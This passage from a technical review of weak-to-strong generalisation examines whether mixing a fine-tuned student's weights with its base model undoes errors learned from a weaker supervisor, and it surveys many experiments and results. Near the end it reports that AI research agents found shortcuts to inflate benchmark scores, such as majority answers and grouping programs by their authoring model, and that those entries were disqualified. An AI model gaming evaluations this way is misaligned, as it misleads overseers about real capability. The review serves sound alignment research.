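The last row is the most relevant to weak supervision, because its wrong labels are the predictions of another trained network. It also has the smallest gain, 1.4 points. With correct labels, the same kind of limit raised a larger network's accuracy on the same task by 2.5 points, so the 1.4-point gain may have little to do with resisting the other network's errors.

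Results for random flips also varied by network and task. When 80% of labels were wrong, setting separate limits for different layers, looser near the output, raised a pretrained vision transformer's accuracy on the indoor scenes from 32.1% to 63.0%. The simple limit raised the small network's accuracy on pictures of birds and flowers by only 0.3 to 2 points. Staying near the pretrained weights can therefore produce a large gain under random flips, but it doesn't always.

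### Averaging several students with each other

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model on the same human preferences, but with the data in a different order and some training settings changed. The average does not include the base model's weights.

Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorises wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights weakens those errors and keeps what the runs have in common. They report that averaging the models' outputs instead preserves the memorised errors. The two methods would be identical in a linear model, so the difference must come from the networks' nonlinearity. Mixtures of weights are therefore worth testing directly, even where averaging the two models' outputs has failed.

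Averaging checkpoints from a single training run is closer to mixing a student with its starting point, but it worked less well than averaging separate runs. The early checkpoints were too inaccurate, and the late ones were too similar to one another. This method also still differs from interpolation, because it weights the checkpoints equally instead of mixing in the base model at a chosen α.

The argument for averaging depends on the runs making different errors. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or hurried people may judge replies by length, bullet points or politeness. All reward models trained on such judgements could learn the same bias, and averaging them would preserve it. Mixing in a base model that lacks the bias could weaken it.

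Accuracy can also hide the effects of wrong preference labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference pairs, some of which had the preferred and rejected replies swapped. With 10% of pairs swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies shrank much faster, and for the smaller of two models it halved when about 16% of pairs were swapped. Scores also depended more on reply length as more pairs were swapped. Accuracy could therefore stay almost flat across mixtures of a reward model while the scores changed considerably, so the score gap is also worth recording at each α.

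### Errors that nobody planted

CUTS needs examples with the same kind of error as the training labels. If the errors are random flips, assigning random labels to new images is enough. For a real weak supervisor, someone would have to check its answers to find the ones it got wrong. On a yes-or-no task, knowing that an answer is wrong also reveals the right one. The checking would therefore also produce correct labels, which could be used for ordinary fine-tuning.

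Subtraction may still help somewhat when the proxy set has the wrong kind of error. Mozafari and colleagues tested this on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. They didn't know the pattern of those errors, so they used 1,000 images with random labels as the proxy set. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%, compared with 71.6% after fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images instead. This is encouraging for subtraction, but they did not measure mixtures with the base model on these data.

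Wrong labels can still be detectable after the student has fitted them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers on labels that included real human mistakes, and the models came to predict 99–100% of the wrong labels. It then calculated which weights each training example would still change, and in what proportions. This pattern differed between wrongly and correctly labelled examples. On small photographs where 40% of the human labels were wrong, the method found 61–72% of the errors, and at least 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

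Across 22 tests with human, web and random errors, retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.6 points on average. Unlike interpolation, this method requires the original training data, and its success doesn't show that moving toward the base model would remove the same errors. It is still another strong baseline for weak-label experiments, because removing suspicious labels and retraining may work better than editing the finished student if the weak labels are still available.

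Some errors are probably beyond any such method. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses preference data with random flips and one judgement per pair of replies, and finds that, in theory, a flip can be identified only if one reply is clearly better than the other. When the two are close, a wrong preference looks much like a reasonable one. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models trained on real human judgements memorise shortcuts specific to their dataset, which can inflate their scores on tests from the same source. A mixture that drops such a shortcut could therefore score worse on those tests while becoming more accurate on other data.

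Distrusting the labels also helps only if there is something better to rely on. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) makes this point about methods that replace suspicious labels with the model's own predictions. Once wrong labels have affected what the network learns, its predictions can be unreliable on the same examples as the labels. The base model avoids this problem because its weights were fixed before any training on weak labels. It may still share the supervisor's mistakes, and experiments with random flips can't measure how often it does.

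## Experiments with labels from a weaker model: the nearest evidence

No published study appears to have mixed a student trained on a weaker model's labels with its base model step by step and measured true accuracy at each step. That includes studies of language and images, and work on both pseudo-labels (a model's predictions used as training labels) and weak-to-strong training. A few experiments have mixed or edited weights after training on another model's judgements, and others have measured how students change as they learn from weak labels.

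### Experiments that mixed or edited the weights

The nearest test of moving back toward the starting model comes from reinforcement learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a language model with 410 million parameters to write replies that a small reward model scored highly. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human preferences. With too much of this training, a language model learns to exploit the small reward model's mistakes, and the larger model's score for its replies falls.

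Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, each with a newly trained reward model. They compared three starting points for each new round: the original model, the latest model, and a mixture of the latest model and the one its round had started from. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited later improvement. Runs that used the other two starting points often failed to recover from early damage.

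This is only weak evidence against recovery. Training resumed from the mixture, so the comparison is between models after another 6,000 training steps and doesn't show how true scores change with α. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for finding new mistakes in its supervisor, while a fixed set of weak labels contains only the mistakes already made.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, do plot a curve for a student trained by a smaller model, but along a different direction in the weights. They adapted Whisper, a family of speech recognition models, to English spoken with ten African accents. Five accents at a time served as the source, with correct transcripts, and the other five as the target, with only a model's transcripts. The method has three steps:

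1. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the source accents' correct transcripts, and another on a model's transcripts of the same recordings.
2. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get a correction, τ.
3. Train a student on a model's transcripts of the target accents, and add λτ to its weights.

When Whisper Small was trained on transcripts generated by the smaller Whisper Tiny, the error rate fell as λ rose from zero to 0.3, then climbed. Other pairs of models showed the same U-shaped curve. So some weights near the student's had a lower error rate, and finding them required no correct transcripts of the target accents.

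However, the correction contains information from correct labels, which a mixture with the base model would lack. The base model's weights cancel out when one fine-tuned copy is subtracted from the other, so the improvement does not come from the base model. On the source accents, adding λτ mixes the student with a model trained on correct labels.

The main results are for students whose labels came from a model of the same size. The table shows the word error rate in percent, averaged over the ten accents. The rate can exceed 100% because a model may insert words that nobody spoke.

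| Model | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 106.5 | 54.9 |
| Student | 89.3 | 47.2 |
| Moving average of the student's weights | 98.7 | 55.6 |
| Student with correction | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| Trained on correct transcripts | 62.6 | 41.0 |

The corrected Tiny model beat the model trained on correct transcripts, so the correction must have done more than undo label errors. The corrected model did better partly because it inserted fewer words that weren't spoken. On Twi-accented speech, it inserted 262, compared with 670 for the model trained on correct transcripts. Whisper Small gained only 2.2 points, and its error rate on Hausa-accented speech rose from 58.2% to 78.0%.

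The moving average did worse than the ordinary student at both sizes. For Whisper Small, its error rate ended up close to the base model's, possibly because the average still consisted mostly of early weights. If so, staying near the initial weights reduced skill without removing enough errors to compensate. But the error rates alone don't show how much of the base model the average contained.

Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, adapted an image classifier to corrupted photographs using only its own predictions, and moved its weights slightly back toward the original after each update. This prevented large losses in performance on other kinds of corruption while keeping much of the adaptation. But they saw similar losses after training on correct labels, so the benefit seems to come from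 recovering the original model's breadth rather than from undoing label errors. They also trained and mixed only the normalisation layers, a small part of the network.

### The rise and fall of true accuracy

The best reason to expect recovery is how the student's true accuracy changed during training in Burns and colleagues' experiments. When the supervisor and the student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had seen every training example once, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the fall. The student apparently learned a pattern in the supervisor's errors and applied it to new questions.

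On language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues warn that the peak accuracies may be slightly too high, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance.

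These gains are smaller when measured in accuracy. If the supervisor scores 70% and the strong ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. Mixing raised accuracy by nearly that much on some image datasets even when the labels were correct, so if a mixture only matched the best checkpoint, its gain could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary benefit of averaging.

A prompting experiment in the same paper gives another reason to hope that mixing helps. Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. For the largest models, averaged over seven language tasks, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. So with a suitable prompt, the base model can be about as accurate as the student. In the linear theory, similar accuracy is the most favourable case for mixing, though the fine-tuned students did not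 use that prompt.

### Why the best checkpoint may not be on the path

The rise and fall shows that training passed through better weights than the ones it ended with. Interpolation follows a straight line from the base model to the student, but the training path can curve, so the two are certain to meet only at those endpoints.

The best checkpoint can have most of the skill and little of the supervisor's error, while each mixture has the same fraction of the skill as of the error, as in the theory section's comparison with early stopping.

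A mixture could still do well if the skill takes effect at a smaller α than the error. For example, if 0.4 of the weight change is enough for correct answers and the error changes answers only above 0.6, any α between those values works. Mixtures of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on randomly flipped labels behaved roughly like this, but a supervisor's systematic errors may leave no such range.

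Saved checkpoints would make this easy to check. For a checkpoint with weights θt, the nearest point on the line through the base model and the student is at

α = (θt − θ0)·(θ1 − θ0) / ‖θ1 − θ0‖²

If the mixture at that α is as accurate as the best checkpoint, the straight line between the two models is good enough. If it is much less accurate, the curve in the path that fine-tuning took matters, and stopping early has a benefit that mixing can't reproduce. Burns and colleagues do not report this comparison.

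### Larger students copy fewer errors

The most capable students may have less to recover, judging by how often students agree with their supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong, even though they were trained to imitate the supervisor and had more capacity to do so. Overall agreement also declined with student size in chess and reward modelling.

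Overfitting was worst when the gap between the models was large, which is compatible with larger students copying fewer of their supervisor's errors. Overfitting measures how far a student falls from its best accuracy, while agreement on errors measures how many it has copied by the end of training. A large student can become much more accurate than its supervisor, lose some of that gain and still copy fewer errors than a small student that never became as accurate. For interpolation, a larger base model probably offers more correct answers to recover, but its student has fewer copied errors to fix.

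Agreement also gives a useful standard for judging a mixture. On a task with two possible answers, the formulas in the section on choosing α give

true accuracy − agreement = ε(2w − 1)

where ε is the supervisor's error rate and w is the student's accuracy on the questions the supervisor got wrong. A student that is right more often than it agrees with its supervisor must therefore get more than half of those questions right. In a handful of settings, the training term that rewards confident answers achieved this. The invented recovery mixture with 790 correct answers gets only 130 of the supervisor's 300 errors right, so it falls short of that standard.

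The confidence term also reduced the benefit of using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training. When the gap between the models was large, that benefit fell from about 15 points of PGR with ordinary training to about 5 with the confidence term. Interpolation might add little to a student trained this way, because both methods would correct some of the same errors.

### Averaging and regularisation that didn't help

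Burns and colleagues also tried several established ways to keep fine-tuning from damaging a model or fitting the labels too closely. None gave a significant improvement. These methods all differ from mixing in the base model after training.

| Method | What it does | Difference from mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Averages the weights over the course of training | May contain almost none of the base model |
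| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights during training | Pulls toward zero, not toward the base model |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Sets no limit on how far the weights move |
| LoRA | Restricts each layer's update to a few directions | Still allows a large update |
| Linear probing first | Trains the output layer before the rest | Full fine-tuning can still move every weight |

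Linear probing is meant to stop a poor new output layer from distorting the pretrained features early in training. In the language tasks, the output layer already started from the weights for "0" and "1", so there may have been less distortion to prevent. The LoRA result is more discouraging because changing the rank of the update didn't help either. But a low-rank update can still encode a supervisor's error, especially one that follows a simple rule.

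When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Reducing a student's imitation of the weak labels is therefore not enough to make it more accurate.

These negative results are preliminary. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune each method, and they list mixing with the base model among the techniques that might work much better with more thorough testing. They also suggest that regularisation could matter more where students can fit weak labels well. Their own students often fit the weak labels poorly, so there may have been few copied errors for these methods to prevent.

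### Open language models on 21 datasets

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Every model was almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and PGR was positive on all of the other 21. EleutherAI scored models by how well they ranked true answers above false ones, so a shift in the decision threshold can't explain the gains.

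Attempts to improve on this mostly failed. The confidence term beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit was too small and uneven to be statistically significant. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. The fresh copies were not consistently better than the original student.

EleutherAI also used the weak labels to train simple classifiers on the base model's internal activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Most of these classifiers did much worse than ordinary fine-tuned students, though they did better on a few datasets. Using them to remove or replace suspicious labels also gave poor results. This suggests that fine-tuning makes useful changes that a mixture would partly undo.

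EleutherAI suggest that ordinary weak-label training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, interpolation has little left to recover at this scale. But they used weak labels to decide when to stop training and did not compare the results with stopping based on true labels, so some students may have trained past a better stopping point.

### Better labels for mathematics

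Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found a much larger effect from wrong labels. They used small chat models as supervisors and large pretrained models from the same families as students. They tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

They improved the training data in two stages. First, the supervisor answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions where enough of its answers agreed. Second, a student trained on these questions answered each discarded question ten times, and they added its most consistent answers to the training set. They then trained the original base model again on the combined set. The table shows PGR in percent.

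| Student and test | All weak labels | Filtered labels | Filtered and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 7.2 | 98.6 | 120.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 36.2 | 112.8 | 121.3 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 51.4 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 65.9 | 119.5 | 126.8 |

PGR again exaggerates the change in the first row, because fewer than 6 points separated the supervisor from the strong ceiling. Accuracy rose 6.3 points, from 75.2% to 81.5%. The final column is somewhat optimistic because it reports the best results across several filtering thresholds. Even so, filtering helped every pair, so wrong labels were probably lowering these students' accuracy by several points.

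On MATH, raising the filtering threshold also lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and cut the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain threshold, students got worse even though their labels were getting better. Shi and colleagues brought back some of the hard questions in the second stage, which added 7 to 22 points of PGR.

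These results strengthen the case that wrong labels do damage. They don't strengthen the case that interpolation can repair it, because every improved student started again from the base model and learned from better data. The base model may also be a poor endpoint. Shi and colleagues note that a small instruction-tuned model can outperform a large pretrained one that hasn't yet learned to give its answers in a useful form. Moving a fine-tuned student back toward such a model could remove its ability to answer usefully before it removes many of the supervisor's errors.

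Burns and colleagues found filtering much less useful. Keeping only the weak labels with the highest confidence helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Agreement among ten worked solutions may be a better sign of correctness in mathematics than a classifier's confidence is on ordinary language tasks.

### A student that starts from the base model's answers

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used conventional image classifiers to supervise CLIP. The images came from DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. Averaged over the styles, the supervisors were 58.5% accurate, and CLIP trained on correct labels was 66.5% accurate.

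Two common ways of adapting CLIP, training a new output layer and learning a better text prompt, overfitted to the weak labels. With ordinary training on weak labels, the new output layer reached 57.7%, slightly below the supervisors. Learning from the supervisors' full probabilities raised that to 61.1%.

Li and colleagues did better by training only a set of class prototypes, one list of numbers for each kind of object. Each prototype starts as CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns an image to the prototype it most resembles, so before training this classifier is the zero-shot base model. After training on weak labels, it averaged 64.7%.

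In a separate test on clip art, five supervisors ranged from 51.3% to 69.5% accuracy. The prototype students ranged only from 71.8% to 72.5%, while new output layers trained in the ordinary way ranged from 62.2% to 69.5%. The prototype students evidently depended much less on their supervisor's accuracy than the new output layers did, which would make sense if most of the students' accuracy came from the base model.

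This is encouraging for mixtures, because a student that starts from the base model's answers and changes only how it compares images with classes can resist weak labels. But the prototype method also differs from an ordinary output layer in how it scores images, so the starting point may not explain the whole gain. The main comparison also leaves out CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, so we can't tell how much the student learned from the weak labels.

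Measuring the path here would take little compute because only the prototypes change. Mixing the original and trained prototypes at ten values of α requires no new training, and the same image representations can be reused for every mixture.

### Shared findings and missing measurements

These studies show that weak labels can teach a strong model something useful and that ordinary training often leaves some of its ability unused, but their results differ on the remedies. The confidence term greatly improved the largest students in the original language experiments, but on DomainNet it lowered the new output layer's average accuracy to 54.0%. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, Lang and colleagues found that it cut PGR on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 3.9% to −10.8%, so the term can evidently make a student more confident in wrong answers too.

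Relabelling also gave mixed results. It helped in mathematics, where the student labelled only questions the supervisor had been unsure about and the student's inconsistent answers were discarded. It did not help consistently when EleutherAI's student relabelled everything. The strong model's own answers seem most useful when there is some way to tell which ones to trust, which a single mixing weight does not provide.

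None of the EleutherAI, mathematics or CLIP experiments mixed a student with its base model. They also do not report how often the base model was right on the questions where the student copied a supervisor error. That number would roughly show how much there is to recover, without mixing any weights.

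## How the answer differs by task

Moving a student back toward its base model should help most when the base model already has the right answers and the student's copied errors have small margins. Both conditions depend on the task. How accuracy changes along the path between the two models should depend on how accurate the base model is before fine-tuning, how easily the student learns the supervisor's errors, and whether the base model makes the same errors itself.

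### What the base model can do without training

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) shows most clearly how the curves differ between tasks. Its mixtures combine pretrained language models with versions that their developers had tuned to follow instructions, and no weak supervisor was involved. The table shows percent accuracy for ordinary linear mixtures of the two versions of each model, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The knowledge questions are exam questions, mostly with ten options. The mathematics problems come from the hardest level of the MATH set, and the instruction test checks whether responses meet requirements such as a minimum length.

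| Model and task | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, knowledge | 42.4 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 43.6 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Gemma, hard mathematics | 16.3 | 26.2 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, hard mathematics | 22.6 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 33.5 | 49.0 |
| Gemma, following instructions | 19.4 | 26.4 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 77.1 |

On knowledge questions, the base and tuned models are about equally accurate, and the best mixtures beat both by around 2 points. On mathematics and instruction tasks, the base model is much less accurate than the tuned model, and accuracy rises as the mixture gets closer to the tuned model. This fits the linear theory, in which a mixture is most likely to beat both models when they are similarly accurate.

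The shape also depends on the model. On mathematics, the halfway mixture is 7 points above the endpoint line for Gemma but 7 points below it for Qwen, which is worse than switching randomly between Qwen's base and fine-tuned versions.

For language tasks, the base model's starting accuracy depends heavily on its size. On the seven tasks where Burns and colleagues tried prompting, which covered science knowledge, reading, social situations and moral judgements, zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes and rose sharply for the largest. With a small base model, accuracy should therefore rise all the way from the base model to the student, while with a large one it could peak somewhere in between.

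That room may be larger in these experiments than in the situation they are meant to model. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in the SciQ dataset, which they used. On tasks that people can't do themselves, a base model would have seen few solved examples, and its knowledge might be harder to draw out with a prompt.

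Fine-tuning on weak labels can also improve the network's internal representations, which is a reason not to undo too much of it. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a new output layer on the frozen features of different models. On a subset of the language tasks, average accuracy was 72% with the base model's features and 78% with the student's, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The weak labels had evidently made the true answer easier to read from the features, even though the student's own answers were less than 78% accurate. Mixing every layer would give up part of this improvement. Changing only the output layer might keep it, but that is a guess.

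### Chess, where the base model can be the better endpoint

The chess games in the base models' pretraining data were between players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale of playing strength. The puzzle task is slightly different, because the right answer is the best move, whereas the game records contain whatever move was played. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned each student for five passes over 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles and measured how often it found the correct first move in 5,000 other puzzles.

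Zero-shot accuracy improved with model size. Some students, all with much weaker supervisors, ended up less accurate than their base models were zero-shot. Interpolating from one of these students back to its base model must therefore raise accuracy overall. A mixture might still beat both, because the student may have learned something about puzzles as well as the supervisor's bad moves, but nobody has measured the accuracy of these mixtures.

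Some of the damage may have little to do with wrong labels. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct answers, using different maximum difficulty ratings between 800 and 1300. The models beat their zero-shot accuracy on the test set as a whole, and often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse.

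This suggests that the best α falls as puzzles get harder. The fine-tuned model is better on easy puzzles and the base model is at least as good on hard ones, so any single α is a compromise. A weak chess supervisor's labels are probably also reliable mainly on easy puzzles, and include wrong moves on the hard ones. If so, a test should report how performance changes with α separately for each range of difficulty. A gain on hard puzzles could come from restoring chess ability that narrow training had weakened, without correcting the wrong moves the model learned from the supervisor.

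### How easily the student learns the supervisor's errors

PGR falls when students copy their supervisors, so it allows a rough comparison between tasks. With ordinary training, Burns and colleagues found a PGR above 20% on language tasks even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between the models was small.

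For a given supervisor, larger students had a higher PGR on language tasks but a lower PGR in chess. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole decline in PGR.

Burns and colleagues tested a remedy that worked mainly in chess. They used a chain of models in which each one labelled puzzles for the next larger one, with two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. This raised PGR most for the largest chess students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Any benefit from interpolation in chess should therefore be compared with the benefit from this method, which avoids some of the damage from weak labels instead of repairing it afterwards.

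Reward modelling recovered the least, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast with language tasks as an open question. Part of the reason may be that the base model has no ready way to express a preference. Before training on preferences, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, good and bad alike, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same preparation. When they also stopped training at the best point according to true labels, PGR reached 30–40%.

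Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the preparation step may have leaked a little useful information. When measuring a path, the starting weights θ0 should be the prepared model's, because mixing with the original base model would undo the preparation along with the supervisor's errors.

Results on the same task can vary greatly with the supervisor. When Lang and colleagues used the confidence term, PGR on BoolQ was −11% with GPT-2 as supervisor but 33% with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same change of supervisor lowered PGR from 61% to 59% on SciQ and from 27% to 21% on CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning about short texts. A curve measured with one supervisor may therefore not hold for another.

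The data the supervisor labels also matter. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests supervisors on images unlike their training images. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student was less accurate than its weak supervisor. Supervisors probably make more systematic errors on unfamiliar images, which would leave more errors for mixing to undo. But the base model may also be less accurate on those images, so mixing won't necessarily recover much of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, even when the loss is large.

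### Whether the base model makes the same mistakes

A supervisor error is recoverable only if the base model tends to get that question right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score, κ, for how much two models' mistakes overlap. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. The full version uses the models' probabilities, but a simple example needs only their answers. Suppose a base model is right on 75% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a supervisor is right on 80%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 65% of questions, κ is 0, and the base model is right on 150 of the supervisor's 200 errors. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.4, and the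 base model is right on only 80 of the 200. The number of potentially recoverable errors is therefore nearly halved, even though the base model's overall accuracy is the same.

Goel and colleagues measured this similarity before weak-label training, for 12 pairs of language models and 15 of the original language tasks. Students gained less from training when the supervisor's mistakes on a task resembled the base model's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation came from differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for them weakened it to −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. The study measured the gain from training, not from mixing, but overlapping errors limit both in the linear theory, so κ is an easy number to check before measuring a path.

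The average accuracies in these experiments are fairly favourable to mixing. The base model scored 75.1%, the supervisor 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the model trained on correct labels 86.3%, so the base model was not far behind the student.

The student's answers also show what a mixture could gain and lose. When the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on correct labels was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which leaves 28.1% of these questions to recover. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, although on yes-or-no questions some could be lucky guesses. Moving toward the base model could lose them.

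They also found that students reverted to their initial tendencies more often on new questions than on training questions. A student may therefore already behave a little like a mixture on new questions, which would leave less for interpolation to add. These students were trained with the confidence term, which probably strengthened the effect.

Shared mistakes may become more common as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. But the study compared models of similar accuracy, so the trend applies less directly to a supervisor much weaker than its student.

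Questions that invite a common misconception are a difficult case. If a false belief appears more often in the pretraining text than its correction, the base model may give it as the answer. A supervisor fine-tuned on correct labels may have learned to reject such answers, and its labels may have taught the student to do the same. Moving back toward the base model would then restore the misconception. If the supervisor also gives the false answer, both endpoints are wrong and mixing them can recover little.

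No experiment here tests that case directly, but two observations support caution. Burns and colleagues found that rewarding confident answers helped little, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even after training on correct labels. EleutherAI point out that a model that repeatedly relabels its own training data may settle on whatever pattern comes most naturally to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task. A mixture close to the base model could have the same weakness.

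### Adding the base model's judgements to the labels

The April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues is the most recent to compare tasks. Its methods rely on the strong model's own knowledge to different degrees. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the base model was Qwen3-4B-Base. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chatbot replies, checking mathematical answers and checking computer programs. Each task had a second test set that was harder or came from a different source. For mathematics, this set contained problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students.

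Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning by hand to reach a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, combines the weak labels with the base model's judgements and reached 0.78. It works as follows:

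1. Ask the untouched base model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it favours each.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of question. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, the base model's preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the base model's preference with the weak label to get a new probability for each reply.
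4. Train a student on the new probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Step 3 follows Bayes' rule:

new odds for A = base model's odds for A × (chance of this weak label if A is better / chance of it if B is better)

Suppose the base model favours reply A by 3 to 1 but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such questions, the odds for A become 3 × 0.3/0.7, which is a 56% chance. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, A's chance drops to 25%. The method can therefore favour the base model's answer on one question and the supervisor's on another.

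EM Posterior combines labels rather than weights. It does this before training, and the final student keeps the whole change that training made to its weights, so the score of 0.78 is not a point on the interpolation path. The score still suggests that the base model's judgements on chat replies contained useful information that the weak labels lacked. It may be too high, because the agents had unlimited access to test scores.

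Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to the other tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about double the best hand-tuned result. The second method, which relied on zero-shot predictions, scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those predictions were much weaker. The researchers don't say whether this method was EM Posterior.

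The mathematics and code tasks also had shortcuts. Agents discovered that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and that they could group programs by which AI model had written them. They could also run the programs. Anthropic disqualified such entries, and the two transferred methods came from the chat task. But a high score on these datasets is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because methods that exploited such patterns also did well on the second test sets.

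The study's production test shows that even the result for preferences may not carry over. Wen and colleagues tried EM Posterior with Claude Sonnet 4 on a different set of chat preferences, using Anthropic's own training system. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had only asked it for a one-letter choice, and suspect that its preferences would have been stronger if it had reasoned first. Anthropic describes EM Posterior as the agents' most effective method, but its chat score of 0.78 was well below the best method's 0.97, so the test doesn't show whether the best method would help in production.

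### Expected curves for five kinds of task

Every curve in this table is an inference. The last column gives the measurements behind it.

| Task | Expected curve from base model to student | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Interior peak if the base model is large; steady rise if it is small | A large base model already knows many of the answers | Moderate but indirect: Hu and colleagues measured peaks without weak labels |
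| Chess | With a much weaker supervisor, highest at or near the base model; with a closer one, highest nearer the student | Weak labels can damage existing chess ability | Good for some endpoints, which Burns and colleagues measured; the shape between them is a guess |
| Preference judgement | Mostly a steady rise, with a small peak if the base model can express clear preferences | Base models' preferences are sometimes informative and sometimes too weak | Weak and mixed: EM Posterior helped in one setting and not in production |
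| Code checking | Steady rise, with losses near the base model | Zero-shot predictions are poor | Weak: one method that relied on them failed, for one pair of models |
| Common misconceptions | Steady rise if the supervisor rejects the misconception; low and roughly flat if it shares it | The base model favours the wrong answer | Inference only |
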